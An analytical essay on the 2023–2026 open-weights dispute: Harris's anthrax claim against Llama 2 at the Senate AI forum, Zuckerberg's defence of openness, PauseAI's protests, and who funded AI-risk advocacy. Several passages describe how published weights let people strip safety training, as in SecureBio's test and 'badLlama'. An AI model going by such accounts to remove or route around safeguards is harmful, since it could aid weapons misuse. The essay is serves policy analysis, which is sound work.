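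The number of witnesses is also unclear, since the same people may have spoken to both sets of reporters. Their memories weren't exact, either. One senator spoke of 26 panellists, four more than on the list, perhaps because the senator was including the hosts. Meta declined to comment on either report, and Harris did not respond to questions about the second, but the Center for Humane Technology confirmed the confrontation in general terms. Harris and Raskin talked about what it was like to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg in a podcast episode the week after the forum.

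The exchange seems to have caught people's attention. The senator who counted 26 panellists said that 24 of them kept repeating that AI needed both innovation and safeguards. But all three of the second report's sources said that the forum moved on without examining the disputed claim.

### Why Harris raised it

In a statement after the forum, Harris said that by releasing the model Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" Harris was objecting to Meta making this decision alone, and the objection would hold even if the anthrax instructions were useless. Meta had chosen the tests for Llama 2 and judged the results, and nobody could reverse its decision afterwards.

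Harris's wider worry was competition between AI companies. *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, from Fox Business, reports that he warned in an interview on the sidelines of the forum that AI could threaten humanity's existence if it stayed on its current path. OpenAI and Google were leading that race, so the warning was at least as much about them as about Meta. He also said on the podcast that OpenAI's GPT-3 could not find security flaws in code. The Center later corrected him, saying that GPT-3 could find them but GPT-4 was much better at it. The error was small, but it is a reason to check his technical claims about Llama 2.

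Two months later, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023) asked whether open models risked catastrophe or were the only way to "dilute the power of big tech". A group trying to protect OpenAI or Google would hardly have raised the second possibility. The guest list was less balanced, since Elizabeth Seger and Jeffrey Ladish had both argued for limits on open release.

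### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Meta published its chief executive's prepared speech, so his side of the argument is better documented. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. The text is more than 700 words and would take about five minutes to read aloud, but each guest had three minutes, so he may have left some of it out.

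Zuckerberg began his defence of openness with national interest. He said that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that it would be better for American companies to set the standard because they could work with their own government. Critics of the senators' letter had cited the Abu Dhabi lab to show how little Congress could achieve by restricting Meta, but Zuckerberg used it to suggest that Congress should want Meta's models to win.

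Next, he argued that Meta could build in safeguards by choosing the training data, looking for flaws, fine-tuning the model and working with cloud companies that would add filters to the versions "most people will actually use". This is a reasonable answer to worries about ordinary customers, but Harris was talking about the few people who would deliberately avoid the filtered versions.

Zuckerberg also compared open models with open-source software, which many people consider more secure because more people can look for problems and share solutions. The comparison holds for faults that hurt the user, who will want them fixed, but not for missing safeguards, which someone who wants a weapon has no reason to repair. Finally, he said that openness "democratizes access" and gives people and businesses a fairer chance to compete. Harris's objection did not address this last argument, which matters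 most to those who fear regulatory capture.

The speech was more moderate than its critics might have expected. Zuckerberg said that Meta was "not zealots" about openness, did not open-source everything and thought closed models were good too. He said that if AI systems came close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the balance would shift and Meta would reconsider. This at least partly answered Blumenthal and Hawley, who had asked in their June letter which models Meta would keep to itself. But a model could help someone make a weapon long before it reached superintelligence, and Zuckerberg did not say what Meta would do with such a model.

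### How alarming was the claim?

Harris was right that Meta could not keep its safeguards in place, because anyone who has a model's published weights can remove its safety training. The altered model also plausibly wrote something resembling a guide. Two people familiar with Meta told reporters that they would expect this of any language model above a certain size unless its maker prevented it.

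Whether the guide would have worked is much less certain. None of the accounts mentions an expert who had checked it. Harris could not responsibly have published the text for others to judge, but he could have shown it privately to a government specialist or to Meta, and said publicly that he had done so.

Meta had already played down Llama 2's abilities. When the company released it in July, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said that it was not among the most capable "frontier models" and that Meta's models were "much, much dumber" than a general artificial intelligence, according to Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023). Clegg had an obvious interest in saying so, but people without one reached a similar conclusion by comparing Llama 2 with Anthropic's models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told the Senate in July that the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks was still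 two or three years away, and his company's models were considerably better than Llama 2. If those models could not yet give reliable instructions for such an attack, Llama 2 almost certainly couldn't either.

Llama 2's anthrax instructions are unlikely to have been both accurate and hard to find elsewhere. Even if anthrax was an unusually easy case, a weak model would most likely get it right only if accurate instructions were all over the internet, and then Zuckerberg's reply would be correct.

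Others thought this argument underestimated the work of finding information. Someone searching the internet has to collect pieces from many places and decide which anonymous sources to believe. A model that puts everything in one answer saves that effort, and it would most help people who lack the patience or skill to do the work themselves.

This would be a good reply if the model were reliable. Llama 2 users would still have had to work out which parts of an answer were true, and its mistakes read as fluently as the rest. The reply becomes more persuasive as models improve, so Harris had a better argument about Meta's future releases than about Llama 2, which he had tested.

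The obvious way to settle the matter would be to give one group the internet and another the internet plus the model, then have experts compare their plans. Neither Harris nor Zuckerberg seems to have offered evidence of this kind. Zuckerberg's answer is also hard to reconcile with Meta's decision to train Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests. If all the information about weapons that the model could provide was easy to find on YouTube, the refusals would have done little except spare Meta embarrassment.

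### What the closed labs said

Harris criticised Meta in front of several competitors who, if the charge of regulatory capture is right, stood to benefit. It is unclear whether they joined in. The Washington Post report mentions some disagreement in the room about open-source models, but the only rival executive it quotes on the subject is Altman, who was speaking to reporters. He said that some open-source releases were "totally fine" and "great", that there might be future ones "we may not want to" allow, and that models needed evaluating along the way, but he did not say by whom. Zuckerberg had also accepted that Meta might one day have to stop releasing its models openly, so the two men held similar views on the principle.

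Jalonick and O'Brien relied on one unnamed attendee, who said that Zuckerberg brought up open and closed models, while Elon Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt talked about threats to human existence. Pichai stressed what AI could do for health and energy, according to ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023). These reports include no comment on open weights from Nadella or from Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had warned in March about the spread of such models.

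Their silence is hard to interpret. Bootleggers in Yandle's sense would be happy to let a Baptist argue for them. But executives with three minutes each might have preferred to talk about something else, and reporters with a handful of sources might have missed what they said. Another remark from the Associated Press's source is slightly better evidence for the alliance version of the charge. The source said that IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed the licensing that "other companies" favoured, but did not name those companies or say how the licensing would apply to open weights.

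Other outsiders, like Harris, criticised companies or industries whose leaders were in the room. With Altman among the guests, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the forum that GPT-4's good results on the entrance exam for American medical schools did not make it fit for medical use. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, attacked the film studios in front of the head of their trade association. The critics did not share a concern about open models. The statement that the teachers' union AFT issued afterwards for its president, Randi Weingarten, was about jobs, schools and the need for regulation, and did not mention open models.

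The capture charge came up on 6 December, at the eighth forum, which covered catastrophic risks. The guests included OpenAI's head of preparedness, a co-founder of Anthropic and a partner at Andreessen's firm. Hodan Omaar, the analyst who had opposed precautionary rules for AI, told Miller that participants discussed whether the alarm about AI was sincere or served purposes such as regulatory capture. Attendees said the group quickly dismissed the capture theory. Their dismissal is weak evidence against it, because some of them worked for the companies under suspicion.

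At the same forum, Schumer asked everyone how likely they thought it was that AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell said that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest, including people who worked for AI companies or invested in them. If companies were exaggerating the danger to win protection from competitors, one would expect their people to give high numbers. However, Miller does not report the answers of the guests from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would matter most for the charge of regulatory capture.

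In May 2024, Schumer's group published a policy roadmap based on the nine forums. Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that the reception was mostly hostile. Some in the industry praised the roadmap, including Krishna, who had spoken against licensing at the first forum.

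## The protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, 29 September 2023

Sixteen days after Tristan Harris confronted Mark Zuckerberg at a closed meeting in Washington, Holly Elmore led a small protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. The protesters focused only on open weights and targeted only Meta. A competitor that kept its own weights closed might have paid for a protest much like this one, so it matters who organised it, what she asked for and where she went next.

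Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard. She had worked at a think tank, which the AI news site DailyAI identified as Rethink Priorities, and had spent years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She said in an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that she had known about the dangers of AI for ten years but began working on them only in April 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

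Polls at the time showed wide support for regulating AI. People in AI safety had long said they did not seek public support because the public would not understand the problem and politicians would think them crazy. Elmore thought the polls showed that reason no longer held. Others were less keen to start campaigning than she expected, so she started campaigning herself and began incorporating PauseAI US, the American branch of the campaign that had proposed the lowest licensing threshold. The pause she wanted went further than the letter's because it would be global and indefinite.

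### The demands and the day

Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, announced the event on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ten days beforehand. She wanted Meta to:

- stop publishing model weights, which she called "irreversible proliferation";
- take the risks of AI seriously;
- take responsibility for harms caused by its AIs.

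Only the first demand would clearly have changed what Meta did. Nobody could check whether Meta was taking risks seriously enough, and the demand about responsibility resembled Blumenthal and Hawley's proposed right to sue any AI company. None of the three demands was directed at OpenAI or Google.

The protesters met at four o'clock on a Friday to talk to staff leaving work. Elmore invited people to sign up through Facebook, which Meta owns, and said in a footnote that she liked the irony. When one commenter asked whether any AI researchers worked in that building, Elmore explained the timing but did not answer the question. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, recalled that during a protest outside a firm where he used to work, management emailed everyone to suggest leaving by a side door, and he did so without thinking much about it.

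Elmore said 25 people came, although her interviewer remembered about ten. She said the protest cost around $2,000, excluding her salary, and that a second one in October cost about the same. One participant in the October protest objected that this left out the protesters' time, which would bring the real cost above $10,000 if valued at $100 an hour or more each. Others doubted that people would have earned that money on a weekend, and Elmore said she had meant only that protests cost little in cash. A group could raise $2,000 without a corporate sponsor, but a sponsor could also easily have paid it.

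### Testing the argument

The protesters argued that nobody can recall published weights, that anyone who has them can remove the safety measures, and that later models will be more dangerous. They concluded that Meta should stop publishing weights before those models arrive. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carried a notice for journalists that contains the fullest version of this argument.

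The claim that released weights cannot be recalled is true. Meta's takedown notices had already failed to stop the torrent of the first LLaMA. But harmless models are just as hard to recall as dangerous ones, so irreversibility alone is not a sufficient argument against release. How much care it calls for depends on how much harm a model could do. The protest also could not undo the release of Llama 2, which people had been downloading for ten weeks.

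Supporters of open models also warned of an irreversible danger. Howard argued that if safety rules left the strongest models to a few groups, those groups "could become more powerful than any state", and that large differences in power had historically led to violence. Howard feared that the groups would grow strong enough to prevent the rules from being repealed. Without that risk, the protesters would seem to have the stronger argument, because Congress can repeal a bad law but Meta cannot recall a model it has released.

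The claim about safety measures is also true. About a month after the protest, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a test of the largest Llama 2 model. *Public Weights?* (jefftk, 2023), written by a colleague of theirs, describes how they cheaply removed the model's safeguards, after which it answered questions about how to obtain infectious 1918 flu. Other people removed all the safeguards to make a version called "badLlama", which plausibly broke Meta's licence, according to Lawfare, a legal and policy publication.

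Elmore had missed a stronger point, that Meta published Llama 2 both as a chat version with safety training and as a base version without it. A reader of her announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, objected that it was misleading to talk about removing safeguards when Meta was also giving away a model that never had any. Elmore replied that she had not realised this. She asked Meta for a download to see what it offered, and the notice for journalists mentioned the base version. Another commenter thought the chat version might still be more dangerous because it was easier to steer towards a particular goal.

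The correction helped her case, but it is odd that she needed it. Anyone working on the protest for a rival lab would have known what Meta had released.

jefftk liked much about the SecureBio paper but thought it hadn't settled on a main point. Showing that a model's safeguards come off easily shows that it can be made to help, but not that its help brings anyone closer to a pandemic. Harris's anthrax story also didn't show that the model's help would be effective.

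The argument therefore rests on the danger of later models. The protesters' notice listed some present dangers, including phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and help with planning biological attacks, but attributed them to language models in general, not to Llama 2. The notice also quoted Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and director of a group called StakeOut.AI, who said that people were already using released models to make non-consensual pornography and hateful content. His claim about Llama 2 was a prediction that it and its successors would "likely enable" fraud and propaganda with unprecedented ease.

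On the Forum, Gerald Monroe doubted that the forecast would extend to biological weapons. He argued that a language model learns from text, while laboratory work depends on sight, smell, touch and fine movement. Unless Meta trained its models on data from real laboratories, he said, they would help a terrorist with the technical obstacles no more than Google could. His argument is reasonable for hands-on skill, but it does not cover the planning and troubleshooting that a person can do in writing.

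Matthew Barnett planned to attend the protest although he was vaguely against stopping AI development. He did not think the Llama models were dangerous yet, but he expected terrorists to eventually use better ones if Meta kept publishing them. He thought a single biological attack would probably outweigh all the good that Meta's openness had done.

The protesters did not say when releasing model weights would become too dangerous, though policy depends on that timing. A later essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, tried to identify the point at which a release would do too much harm. It predicted that open release would cause many deaths once models could help substantially with biological weapons, given the defences then in place. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce that number, so the danger of a release depends partly on things that neither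 Meta nor the protesters control.

Elmore had a reason for not naming a date. Asked in the interview about waiting for the best moment to pause AI development, she called the idea crazy, because nobody knows how close the danger is and governments act so slowly that campaigners have to start early. Her reasoning also applies to releasing model weights. It is a good reason to ask for a rule early but a weaker reason to apply it early, since legislators can pass a law that takes effect only when tests find a dangerous ability.

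*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, took a position fairly close to hers but disagreed about timing. It argued that open weights were unlikely to last, but that there was no need to spend political effort on banning them immediately. Closed models had stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the closed models were safe and the open ones were not, the makers of the closed models would have six months to warn everybody and prepare. That is some comfort, provided that the closed labs recognise the danger in their own models and disclose it publicly, and that governments can do something useful in six months.

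### The argument among sympathisers

Richard Ngo, who shared Elmore's concern about AI, wrote the most popular reply on the Forum. It received 125 points, against 114 for the announcement. He thought that protests easily provoke a backlash, so organisers have to be unusually careful about their message. Elmore had opened by claiming that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". Ngo answered that the existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones most people in AI safety worried about. He advised the protesters to object to Meta's policy because of what future models might do, rather than criticise its past releases.

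Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that releasing future weights would be more unsafe. Ngo, however, expected the direct effects of the Llama models so far to be good "by a significant margin", for the usual reasons that open source does good. He wrote that using "unsafe" for both these models and a future catastrophe was effectively a motte and bailey (making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged). He did not want campaigners to have a record of false alarms in five or ten years.

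Several people thought Ngo was asking too much of a protest. Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, said that most of the public would hear only that Meta's AI was bad, that this was enough to put pressure on a company, and that precision could wait until laws were drafted. A commenter called simeon_c doubted that any social movement had ever been well calibrated, and thought alarmism had probably helped the climate movement. Another commenter, orthonormal, agreed with Ngo and feared that vague campaigning would produce rules against moderate harms from current models but none against the disaster the campaigners had in mind.

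Johnston may be right about slogans, but the licensing proposals of that summer suggest that imprecision also affects policy. The Center for AI Safety and others had proposed thresholds low enough to cover models that hardly anyone considered catastrophic. Ngo's distinction matters because it would have determined whether a rule stopped Llama 2.

Ngo won a second point outright. The original announcement included a demand that Meta stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community", since Llama did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Ngo objected that this accused Meta of not being open enough, when the protesters wanted it to be less open. Elmore explained that open source had earned its goodwill through its history in software, that weights were different, and that Meta's licence terms were arguably anti-competitive.

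Ben West defended Elmore with an analogy. If Meta falsely claimed to be curing cancer, he wrote, a protester could object to the claim while asking for a policy that would do nothing about cancer. Byrnes replied that if Meta gave in and took steps to cure cancer, onlookers would think it had responded sensibly, and would be baffled when the same protester returned a week later to complain that this made things worse. West found this persuasive. Elmore called the point "maybe too subtle for a protest", added "I am learning!", and removed the line two days before the event.

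The deleted line is evidence that OpenAI was not behind the protest. The term that looked most anti-competitive was Meta's ban on using Llama 2's output to train other language models. OpenAI's terms had a similar ban, so OpenAI is unlikely to have suggested that protesters bring it up.

Other sympathisers thought Elmore had chosen the wrong company. A Forum user called Prometheus wrote that three of the four major AI companies were racing to build godlike AI while talking about safety, and that Meta dismissed the safety concerns but was behind and moving more slowly. Prometheus suspected that effective altruists picked on Meta because the other three had drawn on the movement for staff and resources. Here a sympathiser was making the dependence version of the capture charge.

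On LessWrong, one commenter argued that a protest against open release would make the developers of more advanced models look better by comparison. The commenter thought that protests help when most people already agree but are not paying attention, and can backfire when people disagree. Many people would side with Meta, on this view, because giving models away looks generous. Elmore answered that the disagreement was mostly confined to LessWrong and the technology industry, and that the wider public wanted AI slowed down. That was a fair reading of the polls, but it did not show what the public thought about releasing weights. Another commenter, listing arguments for and against open models, counted lower income for OpenAI and Google as an advantage, which someone trying to protect those companies would not have done.

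Financial interests could also bias a critic in Meta's favor. A commenter called Linch, who said he did grantmaking among other things, planned to attend partly to counteract that bias, because some of his funding probably came indirectly from Meta.

A practical reason to begin with Meta was that the issue could attract people who did not support a pause. Barnett did not want AI development to stop, so he would presumably not have joined a protest for a pause, but he was willing to oppose publishing the weights of stronger models. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, welcomed him and said that a broader coalition could form around this issue. But open weights proved harder to explain than a pause. Elmore wrote on LessWrong before the protest that the event was "kind of an experiment" and that getting the message across had already been harder than she expected, even with knowledgeable people.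 She planned to devote her next several events to a pause, which people could support for many different reasons.

### The press coverage

Elmore said journalists showed much more interest than she had expected, almost more than she could handle. She suspected that many of them already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them a story. They asked for her opinion on other ways the company had annoyed people. If she was right, the coverage is better evidence of Meta's bad reputation than of public alarm about open weights.

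IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, covered the protest the following week, and beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* reposted the opening of the article. The magazine contrasted the protesters' complaint with the view that an open approach was "the only way to ensure trust in the technology". It also wrote that Meta had released Llama 2 "without any restrictions", although the licence did set limits.

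DailyAI reported a banner that read "Don't open source doomsday" and a website where the protesters quoted Zuckerberg playing down the risks of open release. DailyAI compared Meta's way of releasing models to throwing a live grenade, but concluded that leaving the technology to a select few might be no better. It also said that open models threatened the market Microsoft and OpenAI depended on. This is the premise of the alliance version of the regulatory capture charge, although DailyAI did not suggest that the protesters were working for either company.

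Researchers who favoured open models made a case that went beyond answering the 25 protesters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Meta's Yann LeCun as saying that the near-term dangers of closed systems controlling what everyone reads and watches were "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open ones. Elmore had treated LeCun as her main opponent. Her notice said he was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI, and that Meta trusted "good guy AIs" to defeat the bad ones. She wanted AI regulated like medicines or aircraft, so that developers, including both Meta and OpenAI, would have to show their products were safe before releasing them.

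CSET also quotes a version of the capture charge aimed at large companies' lobbyists. Elmore was not one of them, so this version would not apply to her even if it were entirely true of the lobbyists.

### Where the protesters went next

Elmore's second protest was in a San Francisco park on 21 October 2023, one of seven that PauseAI and its allies held in six countries. The protests were aimed at the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host. The organisers asked governments not to let any company build a superintelligence, and asked the companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. They also made a charge of regulatory capture themselves. They blamed the lack of suitable laws on lobbying, saying that politicians were mostly meeting the chief executives of AI companies, who would push for measures in their own interest.

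The October protest received less attention than Elmore had hoped. She thought reporters found a conflict outside a company's office easier to follow than a message to a summit in another country, which was partly why she chose OpenAI for her next protest.

In May 2024, a week before another international summit, in Seoul, protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters carried signs such as "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience", according to KQED, a local public broadcaster. OpenAI announced a more advanced model the same day. PauseAI also held protests elsewhere, including in London. The crowd there chanted for safe AI but hesitated over when they wanted it, until somebody suggested "Later?", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* They settled on "Pause AI" and "Now!"

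PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 was aimed at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march in February 2026, when the group joined Pull the Plug, a new British campaign, to walk past the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. Many of the marchers were more worried about art, jobs or data centres' water use than about extinction. Outside Meta, the chant leader asked whether people trusted the technology giants with their jobs, their data and their children. The complaint was about the record of social media companies, not about model weights.

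In San Francisco, a separate campaign called Stop the AI Race held a march in 2026 to ask the heads of AI companies to say they would stop if governments could get everyone to stop. A speaker at the march wrote in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* that most of the marchers seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and that they had mostly stayed away from PauseAI's earlier protests. Nearly all of them personally knew someone else who was going. In July, protesters carried a "Stop the AI Race" banner from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others held up a giant PauseAI sign (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*, Mission Local), but they did not stop at Meta.

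PauseAI's largest rally to date was on 21 November 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The marchers walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills put the crowd at around 1,000, while the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported only hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

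The table lists protests that Elmore or PauseAI organised or joined.

| Date | Place | Target | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | San Francisco | Meta | 25 | Elmore |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco | Governments at the UK summit | 30–40 | A participant |
| 13 May 2024 | San Francisco | OpenAI | About 12 | KQED |
| 13 May 2024 | London | UK government | About 20 | Wired |
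| Summer 2025 | London | Google DeepMind | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 21 November 2026 | London | UK government | About 1,000 | Mills |

If the pretext version were true of these campaigners, they would have targeted Meta and kept quiet about the closed labs. Elmore's first protest fits that prediction, but the later ones contradict it. Of the eight protests, one targeted Meta alone and another targeted Meta and three other companies, while four confronted at least one closed lab. Protesters also asked those labs to give up their staff and their next model, which the labs would mind losing.

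The pause that Elmore described would have stopped only training that used significantly more resources than existing models had needed. Meta and everyone else could have continued until they matched GPT-4, while OpenAI stayed where it was. This answers a possible defense of the pretext version, that OpenAI had the best model in 2023 and a freeze would have kept it in front.

The early protests are better evidence about 2023 than the large marches. Elmore turned to governments within a month of the Meta protest and was planning to confront OpenAI soon afterwards, when only a small circle of people was watching which targets she chose. By 2026 there were many more groups, and different people were choosing the targets. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded that year by climate, civil rights and union leaders, held rallies in 50 American cities, including one of about two dozen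 people outside OpenAI (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026)).

A month later, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic on the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, 2026). Police arrested four people for blocking the doors, including a co-founder of Stop AI, a group separate from PauseAI (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Mission Local, 2026). Anthropic's headquarters are on Howard Street, where Elmore and her 25 protesters had stood outside Meta three years earlier.

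## Who funded the critics and who stood to gain

Holly Elmore could hold a protest for about $2,000, but other people who worried about AI had much more funding. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen called paid critics of AI probable bootleggers without showing who paid them. Reporters began to identify the funders that October, about two weeks after the protest outside Meta, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico published an investigation of AI advisers in Washington whose salaries came from a donor with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

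### The advisers in Congress

The donor was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023) summarised Bordelon's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress.

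The fellow in Blumenthal's office is the most direct known link between a closed lab and the pressure on Meta. Blumenthal co-signed the letter about LLaMA in June and proposed licences for AI models in September. But Lazzaro doesn't say when the fellow arrived or connect the fellow with the letter. Showing capture would require evidence that the fellow was there in time, worked on the letter or the licensing plan, and changed what Blumenthal wanted. A former employee may also be a critic of the company, as several of OpenAI's have been. If the fellow was working for OpenAI's benefit, the result was poor, because Blumenthal's plan would have let people sue AI companies, which Sam Altman had not requested.

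The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had started with $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Several of Bordelon's sources saw a conflict of interest. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in government. Horizon argues that lawmakers struggle to keep up with technology and need people who understand it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes how Horizon trains specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements.

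Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has a reason to present the programme favourably. If the figure is right, the fellowship was not a route into jobs at the labs, but the figure does not show what advice the fellows gave in Congress.

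Unlike Andreessen, who feared too much regulation, the critics Bordelon cited feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules restricting companies. Both complaints could be right only if the donor's network was steering Congress away from rules that would hurt the labs and towards rules the labs could accept, such as licences.

Companies also paid for advisers. Later in 2023, Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staff who worked on AI. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses such posts, drawing on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. One interviewee thought that technical expertise in a congressional office sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. If that is true of Horizon's fellows, they may have made Blumenthal and his colleagues more cautious about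 restricting AI.

The donor also faced a lot of competition for influence. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had proposed one of the lowest licensing thresholds, registered its first federal lobbyist only that autumn.

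### Who paid the nonprofits

By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023). The Center for AI Safety was one of the groups that relied on its funding. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,160,000 for the group's general costs in November 2022. In February 2023 it recommended $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and research prizes, according to *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists a further $4,025,729 for general costs, dated April.

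The Center for AI Safety therefore received about $10.6 million from this source in the roughly seven months before it sent its threshold to the government in June. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, compiled from tax filings, attributes $9.2 million of the group's $13.0 million in recorded grants, or about 70%, to Good Ventures. Another $2.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from donors who can remain anonymous.

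A co-founder of Facebook paid for most of the work of a group whose proposal would have covered most of Meta's Llama 2 models. Most of the money was for general costs, and Open Philanthropy may never have seen the proposal, so the funding doesn't show that he or his staff wanted its threshold. But a donor can shape a debate without giving instructions, by choosing which groups can afford to take part.

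In October 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended a final $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year. It was ending its support just as the group was beginning to lobby. In 2024 the group's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on large models, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. The group was thus backing a bill that OpenAI opposed while partly funded by a donor that had also funded OpenAI. Because the exit grant had not yet run out, this does not show how the group behaved without its main donor.

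Matsakis looked into several newer groups in Washington and found that some had no declared money from Open Philanthropy:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, where Elmore had once worked. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance.
- Eric Gastfriend, who ran a health start-up, said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation entirely by himself.
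- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute said its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

Gastfriend had co-founded a student group for effective altruism at Harvard, and Daniel Colson, the head of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had once been active in the movement. Matsakis placed their groups in the same broad tradition as the ones that Moskovitz funded. Testing the dependence version of the capture charge requires comparing people who share a fear but not a donor, and these groups allow a rough comparison. It suggests that people often held the fear before they received a grant. But James Kwak's theory also covers the influence of friends and social circles, and these people had moved in the same circles for years.

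Anonymous donors are a bigger obstacle to ruling out the pretext version, which predicts that the labs would hide their funding. A lab could have been among the donors to Colson's group, though some of the publicity it funded would have been unwelcome. Colson told Matsakis that his main concern was what would happen if someone scaled up OpenAI's GPT-4 "by a billion".

Neither Matsakis nor Lazzaro mentions the Center for AI Policy, the Center for Humane Technology or PauseAI US. Nobody seems to have found closed-lab funding for any of the three, but this is limited evidence because American charities do not have to publish their donors' names. The groups' conduct is more informative. The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to have the power to halt frontier projects, which would have threatened the closed labs first. The Center for Humane Technology had campaigned against social media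 companies for years before it took up AI, so it had its own reasons to distrust Meta. Elmore, of PauseAI US, took her protests to OpenAI within months.

### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's best-known tie to a closed lab dates from March 2017, when it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant's main purpose was to gain a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares, so it would not profit if OpenAI's competitors had to close.

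Open Philanthropy had personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. These are close social ties of the kind Kwak had in mind, and disclosing them was good practice but did not weaken them.

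The grant drew criticism at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI did not particularly need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously a respected donor's endorsement of it as a safety project. This is compatible with Open Philanthropy's own reasons, since Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would give work on AI risk more legitimacy both inside and outside OpenAI.

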